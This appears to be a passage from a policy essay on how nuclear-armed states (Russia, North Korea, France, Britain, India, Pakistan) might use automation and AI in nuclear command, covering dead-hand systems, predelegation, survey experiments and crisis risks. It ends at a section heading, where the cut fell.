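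Park Won-gon, a South Korean professor, said in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026) that the new framework could let nuclear retaliation go ahead automatically even if Kim could not decide. Either a machine or standing orders could make that possible, so his view doesn't settle whether retaliation would depend on a machine.

The table compares the Russian and North Korean arrangements.

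| | What sets it off | Who or what orders the launch | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perimeter's normal procedure | Prior authorisation, lost contact and nuclear explosions | Officers in a command centre | Several accounts, none official |
| Perimeter's automatic mode | Prior activation, and no order to stop within a set time | A timer | Planned, apparently never deployed |
| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers nuclear command | Not stated | Official text |
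| North Korea's 2026 constitution | Delegation by Kim | A command body | Official text |

The North Korean trigger is the vaguest of the four. It does not require a nuclear explosion, or even an attack with nuclear weapons. In a conventional war, the United States and South Korea would probably bomb command posts and cut communications early on, as most armies would. A North Korean officer who lost contact with Pyongyang would then have to judge whether the enemy had endangered nuclear command or only disrupted communications. Standing orders allow the officer to make that judgement, but one who expects to be punished for hesitating may not do so.

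### The case for a machine

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, argued for a similar system in an article called "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their argument, hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones are reducing the time available to respond to a first strike, so an enemy might hope to cripple the American command system before the president could act. Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", so that no enemy could expect to escape retaliation.

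The proposal does not say whether the machine would launch when sensors reported incoming missiles or wait for nuclear explosions. Launching on sensor reports would save the most time, but the machine would also act on false alarms. If it waited for explosions, it would be much less likely to launch by mistake, but it would not solve the problem of short warning, because the attack would already have landed. It would help only by retaliating after the leaders were dead. The United States has less need for this than most countries, since its submarines would survive to carry out an order from whoever took over.

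Critics also point to failures of automated systems in civilian life. In 2010 automated trading helped cut the value of the American stock market by about a trillion dollars within minutes. The market recovered, but a city hit by a nuclear weapon could not. Software in Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two fatal crashes, even though engineers had far more data on flying than anyone has on nuclear war.

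Another danger is that an intruder could try to set the machine off or switch it off. In wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe, many players who could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. An automatic system would give an attacker one more weakness to look for. Disconnecting it from the internet would not be enough to protect it, because the Stuxnet attack damaged an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection.

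Even Cox and Williams, who think AI could make nuclear deterrence more stable, want a person to decide on nuclear use. The Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to fear decapitation, and its planners still rejected the automatic mode.

### Testing the threat on voters and members of parliament

A government might also want an automatic system to make its threats more believable. Using nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent could be suicidal, so opponents may doubt that a leader would do it. An automatic system would not hold back for that reason unless someone programmed it to. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of contest to two drivers heading towards each other, where one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

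Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to attack his forces there with missiles or aircraft. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In one variant Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that the order was real.

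The table shows how the automated threat compared with the threat that Putin would carry out himself.

| Sample | Would Russia use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line? | Support for crossing it | Risk of an accidental launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Perceived chance about 12 points higher | 20% strongly opposed, against 11% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Perceived chance higher | No significant difference | Higher |
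| 117 members of parliament (MPs), 2024 | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant | About 9 points lower | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

The second and third experiments used milder wording that omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. With this wording, the effect on public support for crossing the line was too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the effect in the first experiment may therefore have come from that statement.

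In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. But explicit threats also increased support for raising defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, which would do little to help Russia in the long run.

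The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they were less willing to defy the machine even though they did not think it was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down to a machine. The result is fragile. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people. On the seven-point scale of opposition, the difference was only 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. The test appears to have counted only differences in the predicted direction, and counting both directions would roughly double the p-value.

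### What a survey cannot show

Participants in the experiments were told that the automatic system existed and was switched on. A real government would have to work that out from intelligence and the enemy's claims, and it might suspect a bluff. North Korea has published its law but has not shown anyone an automatic system. If outsiders cannot tell a bluff from a real system, a state could get much of the benefit without building one, but its opponent might discount the threat for the same reason.

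The scenario also tested a different kind of system from Perimeter, because the imaginary Russian AI would use nuclear weapons first, in reply to conventional missiles or aircraft. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack has killed the leaders is more believable to begin with, so automation might add less to its credibility. Answers to a questionnaire also cannot show how a cabinet would behave with real missiles in the air, or how often such a system would fail. The MPs saw no significant extra risk of an accident, but that is only their opinion of an untested technology.

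Even if an automated threat does deter, it can make nuclear war more likely. Let q be the chance that the opponent crosses the line, c the chance of a launch if it does, and a the chance of an accidental launch if it does not. The total chance of a launch is

R = q × c + (1 − q) × a

The values below are invented.

| | Chance the line is crossed (q) | Launch if crossed (c) | Accidental launch (a) | Total (R) |
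| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leader decides | 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| A machine decides | 10% | 95% | 2% | 11.3% |

The machine halves the chance that the opponent crosses the line, but almost doubles the chance of a nuclear launch. When a leader decides, most crossings end without a launch because the leader backs down, and the machine removes that option. To make a launch less likely overall, the machine would have to cut the chance of a crossing from 20 per cent to below 5 per cent. The government that built it might still consider it a success, because the opponent would back down more often.

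### Delegating, or making sure enough survives

Predelegation is another way to prepare for decapitation, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan used it in various circumstances. Perimeter's normal procedure is a restricted form of predelegation, since the officers may act only when the machine's checks are satisfied. Unlike a program, an officer can notice something the designers did not foresee, such as a foreign leader announcing on the radio that the explosion was an accident. But an officer can also act without authority or refuse to act.

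Survivable forces, such as submarines and hidden launchers, give a successor time to find out what happened, but they are useless unless someone has the legal authority to order a launch and a way to transmit the order.

| | What must survive the attack | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic retaliation | Sensors, computers, a link to the forces and some weapons | A false reading or tampering, with nobody able to intervene |
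| Predelegation | An officer with the codes, a link to the forces and some weapons | An officer who misreads the situation or acts without authority |
| Survivable forces | Many weapons, a link to them and someone entitled to give the order | A leadership that dies without a clear successor |

How much a state gains from delegating launch authority, automating it or hiding its weapons better depends on what an attack would destroy. Suppose a state has 50 weapons, an attack would leave 10 of them, and there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody could order their use. On average it could retaliate with 5. Delegation or automation that always worked would raise the average to 10. Hiding the weapons well enough for half to survive, without changing the command system, would raise it to 12.5. Doing both would raise it to 25.

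Delegation is the cheapest of these options, which may be part of its appeal to North Korea. Han estimates that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and notes that it is adding short-range battlefield missiles. If Kim delegates to units in the field, each new unit adds people who could fire by mistake. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) points out that he could delegate in anything his government *perceives* to be a crisis, so this could happen before any fighting starts.

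If Kim Jong Un delegates the authority to retaliate only to the central command body, fewer people could misuse it, but one attack might kill both him and the body's members. The Soviet Union addressed this problem with reserve command centres, including plans for some on aircraft and trains and one deep inside a mountain in the Urals. North Korea has not disclosed where its command body would be during a war.

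## How do France and Britain differ from the larger nuclear powers?

France and Britain have no land-based nuclear missiles. Each keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, so an attacker who destroyed every base would still face retaliation. Their leaders therefore don't face the deadline in Blair's timeline, where the American president has to decide whether to launch before incoming warheads can destroy vulnerable silos. They can wait until the first warheads land, find out who fired them, and decide how to respond hours or days later.

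France and Britain would gain little by deciding within minutes. A surprise attack might destroy their submarines in port and the French aircraft on the ground, but a submarine cannot put to sea in the time a missile takes to arrive. Leaders protect these forces by sending them out as a crisis grows over days or weeks.

A small force makes each communications link more important. Suppose an order has a 95 per cent chance of reaching any given submarine. A state with one submarine at sea then has a 5 per cent chance of failing to retaliate. If it has two, and their links fail independently, the chance that neither receives the order is 0.25 per cent. France and Britain therefore have more reason to invest in reliable communications than in faster warning.

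### One decider in Paris

Only the president can order the use of France's nuclear weapons, according to the defence ministry's brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (Ministère des Armées, 2026). The prime minister runs a separate system of "government control", which must assure the president that the weapons are safe from interference, that the forces can use them only as the president has directed, and that nobody else can give the final order. Rocha (2024), in *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)*, describes this as assertive control, which requires permanent command, several routes for each order, and equipment that survives attack. The ministry reports that its operations centres are hardened and that its secure national transmission systems have backups, but it does not publish details.

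Rafale aircraft can also carry French nuclear missiles. To prepare an air raid, the president can reserve the aircraft, move them to nuclear bases, have crews load the missiles and order take-off. The president can still call off the raid until giving the order to attack. A crew that loses contact before then has no order to attack, so a communications failure stops the strike.

France cut its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads in 2008. In March 2026, President Macron ordered the first increase since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. He announced it in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), where he also said France would no longer publish its warhead total. The speech introduced "forward deterrence", under which allies can join French nuclear exercises and France can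 temporarily station nuclear forces on their territory. By June, nine countries had shown interest, including Britain, Germany and Poland. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) traces the idea that France's vital interests extend beyond its borders to a 1972 white paper.

Macron ruled out sharing the decision to use nuclear weapons, or its planning and execution. But dispersing aircraft across Europe gives planners more bases, routes and air defences to consider, and it requires communications links to places outside French territory. Macron also expects France to work with its partners on threats and intelligence, along with dedicated means of communication. The president would still decide alone, but partly using information from other countries.

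### What French officials say about AI

Macron did not mention AI in the speech, and the ministry does not mention it in the brochure. Saltini wrote in 2023 that the French are usually silent about AI in nuclear forces because officials and researchers have considered the technology too immature and because the French debate on deterrence is conservative. The first reason has weakened since then.

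The French defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, began work in 2024. In January 2025 its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, described its plans to a parliamentary committee (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). He divided military AI into office software, software that helps staff follow and run operations, and software embedded in real-time systems such as missiles and aircraft electronics. He said sovereignty requires the ministry to have its own expertise, "notably for AI relating to deterrence".

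That remark suggests that French officials expect to use AI somewhere in their nuclear forces, but Rondepierre did not say where. AI might help simulate warheads, which France has not tested since 1996, or guide a missile after launch. Neither use would influence the president's decision. Rondepierre also said that nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that commanders could not control.

The French government has since given defence AI the same status as deterrence, intelligence and cryptography, according to a ministerial statement published by AASSDN, an association of former members of the French intelligence services. The decision is mainly about procurement and aims to cut some purchasing times from months to weeks. Fast purchasing suits office software better than nuclear command, where engineers need time for testing.

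French sovereignty in AI also has limits. A member of the committee noted that the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise was building the ministry's classified AI supercomputer with the French firm Orange. The Institut Jacques Delors (2026), a think tank, worries more broadly about equipment that supports the deterrent but is partly outside national control. Saltini describes one French precaution, which is to make sure the armed forces can keep operating without AI in extreme situations. For nuclear command, this would mean keeping staff who can compare reports and send orders by hand.

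### Letters in a safe

Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Normally, the order would go through the naval headquarters at Northwood, near London, and the submarine's crew would authenticate it before firing. An attack could kill the prime minister and destroy Northwood, so each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the four missile submarines. The letters stay in safes on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office.

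The letter's contents are secret, but the usual accounts describe four options: retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander's judgement, or placing the submarine under an ally's command. The commander may open the letter only after concluding that the British state has ceased to function. One check is reportedly whether BBC radio is still broadcasting.

The letters answer the same problem as Perimeter, but need no seismic sensors or command rockets. They work because the submarine can wait. Suppose that ordinary breakdowns silence the submarine's link to London for two hours on average, and that repair is equally likely at any moment. The chance that a breakdown will last longer than a time t is then

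P = e^(−t / 2 hours)

After 15 minutes, about 88 per cent of ordinary breakdowns would still be unrepaired, so the commander could infer very little from silence. After 12 hours, only about 0.25 per cent would still be unrepaired. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how waiting can replace a machine designed to assess within minutes whether a government still exists. However, waiting would not help if the submarine's own receiver were broken, so the commander also needs evidence that does not depend on that receiver.

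The prime minister can also use the letter to order the commander not to retaliate, whereas the Soviet Union's planned automatic mode could not have withheld retaliation once the timer had run out. But the prime minister may have written the letter years earlier, without knowing who would attack or why. The commander must also be physically able to fire without a code from London, so the arrangement depends on trusting the crew.

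### The network behind the order

Britain plans to replace its submarines with four Dreadnought-class boats, and the government has promised Parliament to deliver all the future upgrades the deterrent needs. The new submarines will serve for decades and need a communications network that lasts as long, so the renewal has to include the equipment that carries the prime minister's order.

Little about Britain's work on nuclear communications is public. The UK government's 2025 overview of its nuclear programmes listed submarines, infrastructure, the warhead and fuels, but not communications, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers plan to use machine learning to route messages or detect intruders. A new House of Commons committee may learn more. The UK government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026) describes plans for the committee to examine nuclear spending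 and programmes, though it might have to keep much of what it learns secret.

### Importing an ally's automation

Britain has a large missile-warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which also supplies warning data to the United States. But Britain has no missile-warning satellites, so it depends on American ones for the earliest alert. Britain can wait to retaliate, so its leaders need this data mainly to take shelter and work out where an attack came from. A mistake about the launch site could lead them to retaliate against the wrong country.

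If the United States added machine learning to remove false missile tracks before sharing its data, British officers would receive the filtered data without having chosen the software, tested it or seen what it removed. They might not even know about the change. If the software wrongly deleted a real track, neither country would see that track.

An ally can also mistake its own data for independent confirmation. The United States could combine a track from the British radar at Fylingdales with other reports and send the result back to London as an American assessment. If British officers compared that assessment with their own radar data, the two would agree partly because both drew on the same radar. To avoid this mistake, the officers would need to know which sensors and software had contributed to the assessment.

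American promises would not necessarily protect Britain from these errors. The 2022 American commitment to keep a human in the loop covers actions "critical to informing" the president's decisions but does not mention the prime minister's. Britain could ask the United States to apply the same standard to the data it shares and to announce major software changes. Britain, France and the United States have jointly committed to human control, but that commitment alone would not ensure that a British officer knew how an alert was produced.

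Britain will soon rely on the United States in another way. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026) that Britain will buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission. The aircraft would carry American bombs that remain under American custody and control. American planning software could therefore help prepare a British pilot's mission, even if Britain never adopted that software for its own submarines.

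France takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning and is trying to reduce its dependence on others for warning. In 2009 it launched Spirale, a pair of small experimental satellites that recorded the infrared background against which a warning satellite must pick out a missile. Its current project is JEWEL, a joint European effort that Macron says will give Europeans their own means of detecting missiles from space. But a shared system would still expose France to errors in software that others had helped write.

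The Ministère des Armées presents JEWEL as a way to detect conventional ballistic missiles and, if necessary, help intercept them. That purpose is consistent with a nuclear force that does not have to launch on warning. But an alert about a missile with an unknown warhead could also reach the officers who advise the president on nuclear use.

### Would they automate the safer tasks first?

Since both countries can wait, we might expect them to automate warning analysis and maintenance more than decisions or targeting. Saltini's comparison partly tests this. The table below lists the uses of AI that she found in official French and British sources, most of which discuss military AI in general.

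| Function | French official interest | British official interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Processing information and improving warning | None listed, though experts see a use |
| Intelligence | Cross-checking data from many sources | Combining data and recognising objects |
| Decision support | Planning and evaluating courses of action | Informing decisions and supporting planning |
| Targeting | Detecting targets | Detecting targets |
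| Communications | Resisting cyberattacks and keeping networks working | None listed, though experts see a use |

France and Britain both want AI for planning, and France is also interested in software that evaluates courses of action. The table therefore does not show a simple split in which the larger powers automate advice and the smaller ones use AI only to repair and monitor equipment. There is less evidence on maintenance. Saltini reports that France values AI for logistics and operational support, but neither government has published an example of AI maintaining its nuclear command equipment.

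The prediction is more convincing for targeting, at least for mobile targets. At the 54 warheads per mobile launcher in the earlier example, an arsenal of 300 would be enough for only five launchers. Macron also rejects graduated nuclear retaliation and threatens damage from which an attacker would never recover, a threat better suited to large fixed targets than to mobile launchers.

French planners still need to get their weapons through enemy defences, and the ministry says it models this years in advance. AI could help them compare missile trajectories or aircraft routes, particularly now that the aircraft may fly from allied bases. Staff could do most of this work before a crisis and check the results. The same software would be more dangerous if a leader were expected to accept its advice within seven minutes.

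Some choices would remain difficult even with more time. France reserves the right to carry out a single nuclear strike to warn an attacker who has misjudged its vital interests. The president would have to estimate whether the strike would end the attack or provoke a larger one. Software could list the possible outcomes but could not determine which one would follow.

### If submarines became easier to find

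The argument that France and Britain need not rush to retaliate depends on their submarines staying hidden. Each country operates its missile submarines from one main base, so an enemy could wait nearby and follow them out to sea.

The next table shows the chance that at least one submarine would survive if an attacker had the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | One at sea | Two at sea | Three at sea |
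| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 91% | 97.3% |

Sending out a second submarine would therefore restore much of the lost protection, but only if the attacker could not use the same method to find both. With four submarines each, neither country could keep three at sea for long, but they could share some of the burden. In the Northwood declaration of July 2025, they agreed that their nuclear forces are independent but can be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. An attacker who believed this would have to find a French submarine as well as a British one.

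A vulnerable submarine would also create a different kind of time pressure. To stay hidden, submarines on patrol avoid transmitting, so a government might not learn for some time that an enemy had sunk its only one at sea. A leader who suspected that an enemy was following the submarine might want to use its missiles before losing them, even though no warning system had reported an attack. Onboard software that recognised a pursuer could help the crew escape, but a false alarm could add to the leader's fear.

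Britain would have fewer alternatives than France, because the bombs for its new aircraft belong to the United States. France could rely more on its own aircraft and disperse them across Europe, but aircraft on the ground are vulnerable to missiles. Depending on them would make warning time more valuable and give France a stronger reason to automate its analysis.

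## How might India and Pakistan use AI in their nuclear command?

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. Both arsenals are smaller than France's, and neither country keeps a missile submarine permanently at sea. A missile from one could reach the other's cities in five to eight minutes, and the two fought each other in May 2025. Horowitz and colleagues' forecast that insecure states will automate more seems to fit both countries well. But both have traditionally guarded against mistakes by storing warheads separately from missiles, and faster software cannot launch a nuclear strike until the warheads are attached.

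### Who can give the order in India

The Prime Minister's Office (2003) set out India's nuclear doctrine in a short public statement, which the Acronym Institute's *Chilling Nuclear Rhetoric, Ongoing Nuclearisation in South Asia* (2003) quotes at length. Only the civilian leadership can authorise a nuclear strike, and only through the Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, of the Nuclear Command Authority. The Authority's other council, the Executive Council, is led by the national security adviser. It advises the Political Council and carries out its orders. A Strategic Forces Command manages the weapons.

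India pledges to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or its forces anywhere, and threatens massive retaliation. The exception is that it may also use them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. Missile-warning software would be little help in such a case, because the difficulty would be identifying the attacker, which might take weeks for a disease outbreak. A longer draft doctrine from 1999 never became official policy (Ramana and Borja 2020).

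India's 2003 statement mentions "alternate chains of command" for retaliation but does not describe them. They matter because India and Pakistan both place their command hubs near their political centres. Saltini and colleagues note that this could create single points of failure. One attack on Delhi might kill the Political Council and destroy the equipment that would carry its orders. In that case, backup communications and a clear succession would help India more than a faster alarm.

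### Canisters and a submarine

Analysts have long assumed that India stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Staff would have to bring the two together before a launch, which would give leaders time to discover a false alarm.

India's newer Agni-P and Agni-V missiles travel in canisters, which are sealed, climate-controlled tubes. The Federation of American Scientists' *India's Nuclear Arsenal Takes A Big Step Forward* explains that a warhead can stay permanently attached to a missile inside a canister, so the crew could launch much sooner. In a video of a 2015 Agni-V test, the canister's seal stayed intact until launch, India's World reports. The video shows that India can fire the missile from a sealed tube, but not that it stores missiles with nuclear warheads attached. Satellite images cannot show whether it does, however good the software analysing them, because a canister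 looks the same whether or not the missile inside has a warhead.

A submarine on patrol has to carry complete weapons, since surfacing in a crisis to assemble them would give away its position. India announced its first such patrol, by INS *Arihant*, in November 2018. Kristensen and Korda now think India may have begun to deploy a few warheads on a single submarine that patrols occasionally. Gulf News' *Watchdog links deployed warheads to India's growing submarine deterrent force* gives their estimate as 12 warheads. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) objects that press reports confuse the normal operation of such a submarine with a high state of alert.

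The table shows how the location of the warhead affects what faster warning could achieve.

| Where the warhead is | What must happen after the order | Could it launch before an incoming missile lands in eight minutes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In storage, apart from the missile | Staff fetch it and attach it, then the crew fires | Almost certainly not |
| On a missile in a canister | The crew authenticates the order and fires | Only if the order arrives within minutes |
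| On a submarine at sea | The crew receives and authenticates the order and fires | It has no need to |

India would therefore gain most from automated warning if it kept many canister missiles on land with their warheads attached.

### The prime minister and the army in Pakistan

Pakistan's National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, includes both ministers and senior officers. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, the authority's staff organisation, the Strategic Plans Division, plans operations, oversees weapons development, controls the movement of nuclear forces and would transmit an order to use them. Dawn's *NCA to decide on use of N-weapons* (2003) cited official sources who said that the authority had to decide unanimously.

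A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the position of Pakistan's army. The army chief, Asim Munir, also became chief of defence forces and gained full command of the Strategic Plans Division, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). A new Commander of the National Strategic Command oversees nuclear command and reports through the army, according to *Pakistan Army*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The Express Tribune reports that an army general must hold the post. An Asia Times article defends the changes as routine reorganisation that leaves final authority with civilians.

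Both accounts could be right, because an amendment can leave the formal power to decide with civilians while changing who prepares the decision. If the Strategic Plans Division adopted decision-support software, it could also run the software and brief the prime minister on the results. Because the division and the new commander are both under the army chief, ministers would have few independent experts to ask whether the software was wrong.

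### Weapons for a battlefield

Pakistan has not adopted a no-first-use policy, as Khalid Kidwai, a former head of the National Command Authority who now advises it, said in a speech in May 2024. Under its doctrine of "full spectrum deterrence", Pakistan wants nuclear weapons for every range and size of target, including an invading army. Its planners fear that India could send eight or nine brigades, about 32,000 to 36,000 troops, across the border within two to four days. The Nasr missile is meant to deter such an attack. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) gives its range as 70 km.

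Leaders might have hours or days to decide whether to use the Nasr, but the target would keep moving. If an armoured column advances at 15 km per hour and the National Command Authority takes two hours to approve a strike, the column could be 30 km from its original position by the time the order arrives. Software that tracked the column and sent its new position to the launcher would solve that problem, but leaders would then have approved an attack on the column without approving a specific location. The software would in effect determine where the weapon landed, possibly on Pakistan's own territory.

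Such a short range also forces the launcher close to the front, where the enemy could overrun it or cut its communications. That gives commanders a reason to prepare the weapons early. Early preparation would conflict with the practice that Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of Pakistan's National Defense Complex, described in 2013. He said that Pakistan kept each warhead in three or four parts at different sites and assembled it only "at the eleventh hour". Kidwai called the arsenal "operationally ready" in a 2024 speech, so Mund's description may be out of date.

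Kidwai has also said that Pakistan's missiles cover all of India, so that "there is no place for India's strategic weapons to hide". But to hit mobile launchers, Pakistan would also need to know where they are. That would take the kind of satellite coverage and image recognition that the United States and China are developing.

### What a few minutes of warning could achieve

When India published its doctrine in 2003, Dawn noted that the statement did not address fears that India's leaders would have only a fraction of the response time that Washington and Moscow had in the Cold War. Short flight times make each second saved by software more valuable. But on the earlier estimate, even if the software worked instantly, leaders would have only about three minutes to decide and launch before a missile on the shortest path landed.

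Faster warning could be more useful for moving weapons than for firing them. Suppose a launcher is in its garrison with its crew aboard and can drive away at 50 km/h as soon as officers confirm an alarm. Detection takes 1 minute 50 seconds, the figure for India's imported radar. People take another 2 minutes 30 seconds to assess the alarm, while software is assumed to take no time. The table shows how far the launcher could get before the missile landed.

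| Missile's flight time | If people assess the alarm | If software assesses it instantly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 minutes | 3.1 km | 5.1 km |
| 5 minutes | 0.6 km | 2.6 km |

If the warhead destroys launchers within 4 km, as in the earlier targeting example, the launcher escapes in only one of the four cases, when the missile takes the longer path and software assesses the alarm. These results are a best case because a real crew would be slower than assumed here.

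Moving a launcher out of its garrison because of a false alarm also does far less harm than firing its missile because of one. If a needless departure (F) did one ninety-ninth as much harm as losing the launcher (M), then by the formula F / (F + M), moving would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeded 1 per cent, a threshold that would be reckless for a launch. In a crisis, though, the departure could itself alarm the other side.

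India has a stronger case than Pakistan for riding out an attack and retaliating later. If only a tenth of its warheads survived, India would still have about 19, which could cause enormous damage if someone could order their use. Like any state that plans to ride out an attack, India would then want automation mainly for damage assessment and communications. Pakistan could also retaliate later, but its short-range weapons are meant to stop an invasion, and waiting would not help it do that.

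India must also consider China. By Mian and colleagues' approximation, a missile fired from 2,000 km away would take 12 to 13 minutes to arrive. But an Indian ground radar would detect a Chinese missile later in its flight than a Pakistani one, because the Chinese missile would spend longer below the radar's horizon. India would need satellites to use most of the extra flight time.

### AI around India's nuclear forces

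Saalman found many military uses of AI in India, but most have little to do with nuclear weapons. The table sorts her main examples.

| Area | Reported AI work | Link to nuclear command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Border surveillance | Uncrewed systems to detect incursions, smuggling and terrorism | None stated |
| Drones | The Ghatak combat drone, in development, and teams of ground robots for reconnaissance | No nuclear mission defined |
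| Site protection | Indrajaal, a system against drones that could guard nuclear installations | Protects buildings, not decisions |
| Aircraft | A Thales processor that analyses images taken from Rafale jets | Indirect, because the jets can carry nuclear weapons |
| Ships | Software to monitor engines, power and damage on future warships, including nuclear vessels | None before an order |
| Manufacturing | Design and production of Agni and Prithvi missiles | None, since the work precedes deployment |
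| Missile defence | A few academic studies of possible uses | Theoretical |

The manufacturing example is based on a defence website's report of remarks by the director of an Indian missile laboratory. Saalman also lists the Akash among the nuclear-capable missiles that benefit, but the Acronym Institute described it in 2003 as an anti-aircraft missile whose 50 kg payload was probably too small for a nuclear warhead. She infers from France's upgrades to its own Mirage jets that some of India's older Mirages may have AI, but the French upgrades are weak evidence about Indian aircraft.

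Saalman's survey contains no evidence that India uses AI in nuclear command, because none of her Indian examples is a system that warns leaders of a nuclear attack, advises the Political Council or transmits its orders. Either secrecy or restraint could explain this. A 2018 defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare as a field for AI but gave no details, and a wide-ranging 2022 report on military AI from the Department of Defence Production did not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with Saalman, though the interviews she cites date from 2018.

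Retired officers and academics have been more willing to discuss AI in nuclear command. The officers recommend human oversight and measures to build confidence between rivals, while the academics mostly study how AI could cause escalation. Saalman cites a 2023 article by P. Menon whose title calls for India to declare that it will not let AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously. India would give up little by declaring this if its warheads were still in storage, but the declaration would mean more as it loads them into canisters.

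### An open question in Pakistan

Saalman did not survey Pakistan, so there is no list of its border systems, drones, factories and missile defences to compare with India's. Kristensen and colleagues do not mention AI when they describe Pakistan's nuclear command, but they were not looking for it and had few official documents to work with, so the omission is not evidence that Pakistan uses no AI. Pakistan does not regularly publish an account of its nuclear posture, and most of what outsiders know comes from retired officials.

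Kristensen and Korda assume that states now use AI in nuclear command mainly for support tasks, such as predicting equipment failures, training staff and routinely monitoring forces. Their assumption is about nuclear-armed states in general, so we can infer little about Pakistan in particular from it. If Pakistan keeps its warheads in parts at several sites, a plausible early use of AI would be software to track the parts and their guards. But an intruder who read the software's records would learn where every part was.

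### May 2025

On 22 April 2025, terrorists killed people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India responded in May with conventional missile strikes on Pakistan, and several days of fighting followed. Some of the air and missile bases India hit probably have nuclear missions, according to Kristensen and Korda. One was Sargodha, where Pakistan later sought contractors to repair the runway. Local videos also appeared to show an explosion at the nearby Kirana Hills, a site long linked to Pakistan's nuclear programme. India denied targeting it.

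Both countries have dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. During the 2025 fighting, a perfect warning system could have tracked every missile heading for Sargodha without detecting what it carried. If Pakistan had automated its retaliation for attacks on its nuclear bases, the system could have started a nuclear war even if it had detected a real attack and identified the target correctly. Training software on data from that fighting would not solve this problem, because every missile in the data carried a conventional warhead. The software could learn to treat all Indian missiles as conventional, and so misclassify a nuclear one.

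Conflicting news reports would also have confused decision-support software. On 10 May, Pakistan's prime minister reportedly summoned the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then said the meeting had never happened. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, accepts that there was no meeting and interprets this as deliberate restraint. In the 2019 crisis, the authority did meet, and a senior official then made a thinly veiled nuclear threat. A language model used to detect signs of escalation might have learned from 2019 to treat a reported meeting as a serious warning. An analyst reading its summary on 10 May would have needed to know that the report was disputed.

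The crisis also unfolded over a much longer period than a missile's flight. The reported meeting came 18 days after the Pahalgam attack, so leaders had time to consult and to signal restraint. Kristensen and Korda say both sides deliberately took steps to keep the fighting conventional, but they still see a risk of rapid escalation in another conflict. Kristensen and colleagues do not discuss whether either side used AI in the fighting, so readers cannot learn from their account how such software performed.

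Pakistan's armed forces have since emphasised their conventional successes more than the bomb. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) attributes this partly to domestic politics. In *Chaghai, Marka-e-Haq and Deterrence by Design* (2026), Kazmi, an adviser to the Strategic Plans Division, still presents nuclear weapons as the means of preventing war. If the conventional forces now have first claim on money and prestige, they may also adopt AI first. Any software they used to find and strike Indian missile launchers could not distinguish dual-capable launchers carrying nuclear warheads from those carrying conventional ones.

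## What happens when unlike systems face each other in a crisis?

Two nuclear command systems could push each other towards war even if both worked as designed. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how a small chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect. One state fears that its rival might strike. The rival knows this, worries that the fear could prompt an attack, and becomes more inclined to strike first, which makes the first state's fear more reasonable.

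### A model of striking first

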